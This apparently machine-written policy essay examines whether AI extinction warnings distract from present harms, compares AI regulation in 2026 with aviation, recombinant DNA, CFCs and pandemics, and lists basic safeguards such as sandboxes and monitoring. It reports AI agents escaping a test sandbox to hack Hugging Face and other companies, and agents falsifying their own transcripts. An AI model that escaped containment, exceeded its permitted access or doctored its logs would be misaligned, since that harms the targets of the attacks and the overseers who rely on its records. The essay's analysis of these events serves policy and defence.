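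Swoboda and colleagues collect similar statements from other press coverage. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the extinction story a diversion spread by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity, and said that dwelling on the idea "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data and Society said in MIT Technology Review's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023) that the warnings imply "we haven't seen real or serious harm yet".

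Gebru objects partly to the motives behind the warnings, and Mitchell objects to their effects. Only the effects matter in setting a budget, because a sincere warning can distract people as much as a cynical one.

### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype about AI and investment in it increase;
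   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument is that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examine whether each supposed effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument "largely unsupported". One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers have good reason to check their evidence.

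Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction, which seems right. Commentators disagree about whether the warnings help to sell AI. In September 2026, Ian Bremmer argued in GZERO Media that they do, because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares and had reason to make their models sound all-powerful. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because politicians were using them to demand pauses that could damage those share sales.

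Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent, but point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down risks. The events of September 2026 support the critics slightly more, because people from AI companies gave the warnings and made the best-known proposals. But Amodei's proposals went beyond self-regulation, since they included outside evaluators and later a law.

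The evidence on how companies steer discussion is thin. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That shows how a company responded to public embarrassment, but not what it talks about when it lobbies. They also mention a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop its employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If that is true, the company was very unlikely to be using such risks to distract regulators.

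Swoboda and colleagues also dispute the conclusion itself, citing evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. That rules out a collapse of interest, but it doesn't show whether interest would have grown more without the warnings. Suppose newspapers printed 100 stories a month about present harms before the extinction statement and 150 afterwards. Without the statement they might have printed 180, in which case it reduced coverage by 30 stories a month, or they might have printed 120, in which case it increased coverage. Swoboda and colleagues also admit that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from a training dataset might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against a takeover.

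Attention isn't a single resource, either. The public's concern, legislators' time and donors' money can each run short separately.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for every group.

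Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the headlines about existential risk.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
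| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold for significance, three or four would pass by chance even if none were true, so they corrected for the number of hypotheses. After the correction, the only statistically significant figures were the two in the first row and the +0.18 in the second. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm in both experiments, and more capable of immediate harm in one.

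The exception is the −0.42, the largest effect in the table. It goes in the direction the critics predict and only just missed significance after the correction. But it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi's figures for that experiment make it unlikely that the rated likelihood or impact of immediate harms fell by more than about 0.2 points. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

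This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make a person worry less about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about public debate as a whole. The participants read five headlines once, whereas people have heard about AI and extinction for years. The experiments also didn't test what happens when stories compete for space. A person can rate every danger as serious, but an editor who leads with extinction has to leave another story off the front page. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that weighs her study against the critics' case, still counts agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

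Concern is also different from salience, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology. Concern is what people express when asked about AI, while salience is how AI ranks against everything else on their minds. Concern about AI is high, but in Gallup polls only about half a percent of people name AI or the advance of technology as the most important issue. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of them are thinking about something like a data centre being built nearby. Hoes and Gilardi's main results are about concern, whereas the distraction argument is mostly about salience.

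The public pays little attention to AI, so warnings of extinction might draw that attention away from present harms, or they might be the only way to increase it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, found little sign of either. They wrote in November 2025 that campaigns based on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction warnings had not captured the public's attention, and campaigners who relied on them had chosen a poor message. A resignation ten months later made that conclusion look less secure.

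### Legislators' time

Critics complained in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, wrote in Prospect that he fears regulators who plan for a fantasy will "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

The actions of legislators and governments up to 2024 don't fit very well with the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one that concentrated on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He said it might burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Britain's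 2023 AI summit did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues consider that normal for an international meeting, just as a climate summit discusses global warming rather than local air pollution.

A count of laws is a poor measure of legislators' time, though. California's legislators drafted, amended and debated the bill that Newsom vetoed, and they could have spent those hours on bills about surveillance or hiring software. We can't measure the loss without knowing what they would have done instead, and many of them might have turned to housing or schools.

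Warnings of extinction might also weaken support for AI safety by making it sound silly. The AI governance researcher Kasirzadeh (2025) argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that equating AI safety with preventing extinction makes practical lawmakers wary because it sounds like science fiction, and can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. She wants legislators to write rules about failures that engineers can already observe, which wouldn't require deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

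### Money

Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk. Extinction therefore didn't dominate academic research on AI safety. The review probably understates the amount of work on takeover, because much of it appears in blog posts and preprints that haven't been peer-reviewed.

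The effect on grants is harder to judge. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for AI ethics organisations, but whether those organisations lost any money depends on what the donors who fund work on extinction would otherwise have supported. If a foundation has $10 million for AI and gives $4 million of it to research on takeover, at most $6 million is left for work on bias and surveillance. But if the $4 million comes from a donor who would otherwise have bought malaria nets, the money is diverted from malaria prevention rather than from work on bias. Many of the largest supporters of work on extinction are effective altruists, who compare causes as different as AI and malaria when deciding what to fund, so the second case is probably common.

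Public institutes can sometimes work on both extinction risks and present harms. Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from the most advanced models, also awards the grants mentioned earlier for protecting societal systems. An AI company that gave up safety research would more likely spend the money on building a stronger model than on auditing someone else's hiring software.

The 2020 estimate of spending on catastrophic risks from AI was $50 million. Even if that spending had grown tenfold by the time investors put $25.2 billion a year into generative AI, it would have been about 2 percent of their investment. People who study present harms and people who study extinction are both short of money mostly because so much goes into building AI.

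### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". His announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left before he owned any of its shares, which makes it hard to argue that he was advertising the company. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what it would do under more pressure.

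Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. When Geoffrey Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." In *Prospect*, the linguist Emily Bender objected to how the coverage decided who counted as an expert. She argued that reporters listened in awe to people from the industry, whether they were selling AI or warning about it, and ignored other critics or treated them as token sceptics.

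Narayanan and Kapoor compare this coverage with that of the summer's break-ins by AI agents, which they say produced a smattering of headlines, orders of magnitude less coverage than Coxon's resignation. They say this is because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction frightens everybody. They add that many people who work on AI safety were frustrated that nobody had noticed the break-ins, and were eager to talk to reporters once they had a story. Readers then learned that executives who thought AI might kill everyone were still racing to build it.

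The comparison shows that reporters prefer covering extinction to covering computer security, but not that extinction crowded out the break-ins, which had attracted little notice even before Coxon resigned. His resignation may even have drawn attention to them, and some readers probably heard of them only because of the warning. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the debate that Coxon had intensified, reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Mint's story about him also mentions the companies' incidents.

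People who defend the warnings can also point to results. Texas Public Radio credits Coxon with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown, and Big Technology reports that politicians responded to the researchers' warnings by calling for hearings and pauses. Within a week of the resignation, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. Coxon was not the only cause, since Amodei was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face. The warnings led companies to make promises and politicians to speak up, but that is not the same as passing laws or setting budgets.

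### Which harms lose out

Bremmer thinks people who warn of extinction should talk about nearer threats instead. In the same few weeks, he writes, Anthropic had disclosed that Iran used its AI to attack American ships, that China used it to watch the Uyghur minority, and that military researchers tried to use it to make bioweapons. He complains that Coxon, asked how AI would end humanity, could only suggest a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. But those are close to the threats Bremmer wants discussed. A government that screened orders for synthetic DNA and repaired its power grid in response to Coxon's warning would be doing much of what Bremmer wants.

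Other present harms need remedies that have little in common with safeguards against AI escaping human control. An ITWeb column warns that an agenda built around hypothetical superintelligence could divert attention from insecure products, surveillance, concentrated power and the water and electricity that data centres use. Work on containing AI agents should make products more secure, but it would not help a Uyghur family under government surveillance, because the surveillance software is working as its operators intend. The distraction argument is therefore strongest for harms that people inflict with AI they fully control. A funder who takes it seriously could reserve some money for those harms and use security budgets both to secure current products and to contain AI agents.

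Brookings would divide the effort by urgency, with most of it going to present harms. It adds that research on misalignment in present systems might provide clues to the more distant danger, so the two kinds of work can support each other even as they compete for money. Dividing by urgency is sensible when the budget is limited, but the proportions have to change with the evidence. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Anthropic says it now delegates some of that work to AI, and agents have broken into real companies. By Brookings' own reasoning, some of what it called distant has become urgent, and the share for controlling AI systems should rise.

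*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published that December in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, goes further. Its subtitle calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance", and if AGI is an illusion, money spent preparing for it is wasted. But a government doesn't have to believe in AGI to pay someone to find out how OpenAI's agents got out of their test.

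## Whether laws and institutions act in time

Flying became safe in large part because people investigated accidents. Pinker takes the fall in accidental deaths as evidence that societies make their technologies safe, but they have done so much faster for some technologies than for others and have done almost nothing about a few dangers. Whether AI will become safe as flying did depends on why the successful efforts worked.

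### Four earlier dangers

In 1908 an American army lieutenant, Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in the crash of a powered aeroplane. Congress passed its first air safety law, the Air Commerce Act, 18 years later, in 1926. It required the Commerce Department to license pilots, inspect aircraft and investigate accidents. The airlines had wanted a law because fear of flying was losing them customers. Later responses were quicker. When two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard, Congress took 26 months to create the Federal Aviation Agency. Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician, and a colleague estimate that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

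Even this system can weaken. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after two of the planes had crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Biologists restricted research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, before anybody was hurt. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these precautions into guidelines. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Companies didn't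 have to follow them but mostly did. Experiments soon suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared, and within a few years the NIH began to relax the rules.

Governments took longer to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but there was no worldwide limit. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty first required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop. Countries outside the treaty faced trade restrictions, and rich members paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply. Countries have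 since phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

Governments handled pandemics much worse. In September 2019 a board set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, which would be $8 billion to $16 billion for the whole world. Covid-19 appeared within months. The WHO estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, and the International Monetary Fund expected it to cost more than $12 trillion in lost output by 2024, enough to pay for at least 750 years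 of preparation. The American government had handed out most of its emergency stock of N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never properly replaced them.

| Danger | Who saw the harm | How fast feedback came | Who paid | How long rules took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | Passengers, newspapers, investigators | Within hours of a crash | Airlines, and passengers through fares | 18 years after the first death; 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision |
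| Recombinant DNA | Nobody; researchers foresaw it | Within a few years, from experiments | Laboratories and their funders | 23 months after Berg's letter |
| CFCs | Scientists with instruments | 11 years after the warning | A few manufacturers, their customers and rich governments | 13 years after the warning |
| Pandemics | Everybody, but decades apart | Decades | Taxpayers | Binding duties since 2007, often neglected |

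### What made the difference

Aviation had three advantages. Its failures were easy to see and society survived to learn from them, someone was responsible for investigating what had gone wrong, and a regulator could ground the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which now investigates American accidents, has no power to make rules, so it can criticise the agency that does.

Governments had many investigations of pandemics too, but investigation achieves little unless somebody can act on the findings. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them. The International Health Regulations oblige nearly every country to be able to detect and report outbreaks, but the WHO can't penalise countries that don't comply. Politicians also get little credit for preventing outbreaks.

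The biologists acted without a visible failure to prompt them because one funder had power over most of the laboratories and few people yet had money at stake. The NIH relaxed its rules because the danger seemed small, so we can't tell whether the rules prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

Money also mattered, since few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support controls and expected to sell the substitutes. AI companies lose customers if their products misbehave, so they share some of the airlines' interest in safety. But unlike with CFCs, no company sells a substitute for having the most capable model.

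AI meets the first condition only partly. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was visible and did little damage, but it began inside a company, and the public learned of it because the companies disclosed it. A loss of control that people couldn't reverse would not meet this condition at all. No one yet investigates AI accidents as the safety board investigates crashes. Europe and a few American states have the power to enforce, though the states' power is weaker.

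### Europe's new powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office authority over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, in which the Commission explicitly includes loss of control. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent would be $1.5 billion.

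The office began using these powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In one, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for a misleading answer, and an inadequate one can lead to an evaluation of its model. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects companies to be ready. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

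*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected Europe, and what they had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, who want these questions followed by evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check. The case of the 737 MAX supports their request, because the US regulator had delegated much of the plane's safety certification to Boeing.

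Europe may not enforce its AI Act forcefully. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has refused to sign the voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply, and that X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the law itself. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. An official at the research group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the law is enforced for years, so the important decisions may come by February 2027.

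### Three American states

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for developers that earn over $500 million a year. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stronger bill, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Large developers must publish a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

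New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds but sets stricter deadlines. From 1 January 2027, developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that large developers must give the state a summary every three months of their assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Internal use matters because July's attack came from a test inside OpenAI. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law covers models developed or operating in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. The state's attorney general has announced a unit to enforce AI law. Governor Hochul has also opened a university centre, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will independently evaluate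 advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks.

Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has similar requirements and adds independent audits of whether companies comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6 percent of revenue for any company that counts as large, and much less for the leading ones, so the fines are unlikely to deter them much, though publicity and lawsuits may deter them more.

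California's law failed its first serious test because it did not cover the summer's break-ins by AI agents, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, says this was a mistake. A likely reason for the gap is that the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Aviation learned a great deal from near misses, which American pilots have been able to report confidentially since 1976. Regulators lose the chance to learn this way when a law covers only incidents that hurt someone. By late August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was asking California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

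California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older law instead. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) sets out his view that developers must keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI under laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court may reject these allegations. His office also said the full number of such attacks was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

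Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies SB 53 matters beyond the state. But federal opposition can also stop a state bill. A Utah bill that resembled California's law passed a House committee without dissent. Then, in February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

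### Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Four months later the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

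As written, the bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents that occur within structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and used a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Exempting tests is understandable, since they are meant to provoke bad behaviour safely, but the exemption should end when the agents leave the test.

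The elections of November 2026 improved the chances of a federal law. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is enough to pass some bills but well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so any law Trump opposes will need many Republican votes. Members of both parties are discussing safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports. The most developed of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind. Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to cover AI systems that help build their successors, but her Republican partner hasn't agreed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports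 that there was still no clear consensus in early December. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects openings for both parties but calls the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

### Promises without penalties

Until a law passes, the federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 16 companies' public conduct with earlier commitments they had made to the Biden White House, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company with excellent but secret security would also get zero. Even so, outsiders have little reason for confidence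 in a promise they can't check.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was more specific. In 2023 it said it would stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards weren't adequate. It withdrew this pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The usual defence of racing, that rivals would be less careful, applies here too. But competitors are close behind most of the time, and a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the exception applies when people would most want a pause.

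Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It asks each company for four things:

- controls that monitor its models and stop them hacking or entering other systems unexpectedly;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

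A company that carried out these measures properly would be safer. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) and names no common auditor or standard way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company can therefore choose its auditor and how it is tested, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

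On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for the accord. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Four months from signature to working audits would be faster than any law discussed here, but nobody can fine a company that misses the dates.

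Laws can give some force to promises. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. Such a law is better than an accord nobody can enforce, but a company can still rewrite its framework, as Anthropic rewrote its pledge, and a legal duty to keep promises gives companies a reason to promise less.

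### Measuring the lag

The AI Act shows how long a binding rule can take even when legislators start early. Druzin and colleagues date the Commission's proposal to April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal barely covered general-purpose models, so legislators had to add rules for them when ChatGPT's successors were already on sale. The table compares the later steps with the progress of AI agents, on the assumption that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months, the average Bengio and colleagues report.

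| Date | Step | Months since ChatGPT | Length of tasks, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 | 1 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | 20 | 7 times |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 32 | 24 times |
| August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine them | 44 | 78 times |

If the doubling time were four months, the last figure would be about 2,000. If Congress instead took as long to respond to the Hugging Face incident as it did to the Grand Canyon collision, a law would come in September 2028, when agents could complete tasks 13 times as long as in July 2026. By comparison, the airliners of 1958 were less than twice as fast as those of 1956, the year of the collision.

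These multiples measure ability, not danger, and improvements in the models don't by themselves make a rule useless. For example, a duty to report incidents within 72 hours works as well for a strong model as for a weak one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

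Even general rules contain details that go out of date. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a developer in 2029 could match a 2026 model that took 10²⁶ operations with only an eighth as many, and the laws would not cover the new model. The companies at the frontier would probably still be covered, because they keep training larger models. Legislators could let an agency adjust the threshold, which is quicker than passing a new law.

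### Early by one standard, late by another

By the standards of the earlier cases, AI regulation has moved quickly. The EU, California and New York had written rules for the most advanced models before the attack on Hugging Face, whereas people had been dying in aeroplanes for 18 years before Congress acted. Six weeks after the attack, the EU's AI Office was sending out formal requests for information, and within about four months a state had sued. Starting less than six months after the attack, companies will have to report incidents to New York within 72 hours. Voters are also paying attention. In one exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. If AI's failures keep happening one at a time and leave people able to respond, this is roughly how the early years of bringing a technology under control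 should look.

People who find the response too slow can point out that most of the rules make companies describe their risks and report their accidents, while few let an official stop anything. California's law didn't cover the first attack by AI agents, and Congress's quickest response probably wouldn't have covered it either. The federal government has authority over the leading companies, but it can't enforce its accord, and AP reports that the president has called for "self-policing". Meanwhile, the models the rules are meant to cover keep changing.

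The encouraging reading is more convincing for failures like the ones so far. Legislators can fix a bad definition, and OpenAI itself now wants them to. The world could also tolerate 13 years of argument about CFCs because the ozone layer can recover, although scientists don't expect the Antarctic hole to close until about 2066. But governments couldn't catch up after a permanent loss of control, and the pandemic record suggests that they are bad at preparing for something they haven't recently suffered.

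That is a reason to pay for investigators and inspectors early, even for someone who expects institutions to cope. The National Transportation Safety Board costs about $140 million a year and has about 400 staff. A similar body for AI, with the right to enter a company and read its records after an incident, would be cheap compared with almost any budget discussed earlier. It would work only if another agency had the power to act on its findings.

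## What basic safeguards are and how well they were applied in 2026

Pinker and people who fear an AI takeover would ask AI companies for many of the same precautions. The table lists eight, and the last column gives a reason unrelated to takeover for wanting each one.

| Safeguard | How it reduces harm | Reason to want it without fearing takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers find faults before customers depend on the model | It catches products that leak data or give dangerous advice |
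| Isolated test environments | A model that misbehaves in a test can't reach anybody else's systems | They also contain ordinary faulty or malicious software |
| Least privilege (no more access than the task needs) | A system can damage only what it can reach | It limits the damage from stolen passwords and employees' mistakes |
| Monitoring | Staff notice trouble while they can still stop it | It catches human intruders |
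| A tested means of shutdown | Staff can stop the harm quickly because they have practised | Badly written software can do harm very fast |
| Incident reporting | Other companies can fix the same weakness | Victims learn that they need to change their passwords |
| Outside audit | Someone with no interest in the release date checks the company's claims | Companies neglect security that customers can't see |
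| Staged access | A few users find faults before millions do | It limits the reach of an ordinary bug |

None of the eight safeguards requires believing in an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions a shutdown rule from finance, the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Stock markets adopted new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part.

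People who fear takeover want stricter versions of these safeguards. For example, they want a log of a program's actions that the program can't alter, whereas the program's own log is enough for someone who worries only about bugs. That difference has shrunk, because companies now have a reason to protect their logs whatever they think about extinction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face, found that OpenAI's agents had worked out ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications.

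### From a written rule to a working safeguard

A rule in a policy document works only if the company enforces it. A company has rigorously implemented a safeguard when a named person is responsible for it, somebody checks that it works, the company records the results, and a failure has a consequence, such as ending the test.

Take the isolated test environment, or sandbox. Companies measure how well a model can hack by giving it hacking tasks on computers cut off from everything else. Suppose the written rule is that a model in such a test must not reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes checks that the company now makes and asks outside testers to make. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who may stop a test or approve a restart. A company that combined the two, and kept records,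 would do roughly this:

1. It names the person responsible for the sandbox, and says who else may stop a test.
2. Before every test, staff verify that the sandbox connects only to the model, and that the keys for this connection are outside it.
3. Staff have the model look for a way out, under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. They tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
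4. Staff confirm that every task has a solution.
5. During the test, a monitor that knows the permitted targets watches the model, alerts a person if it goes beyond them, and ends the test.
6. Staff record the result of each check. After a failure, the test restarts only when someone with the authority approves it.

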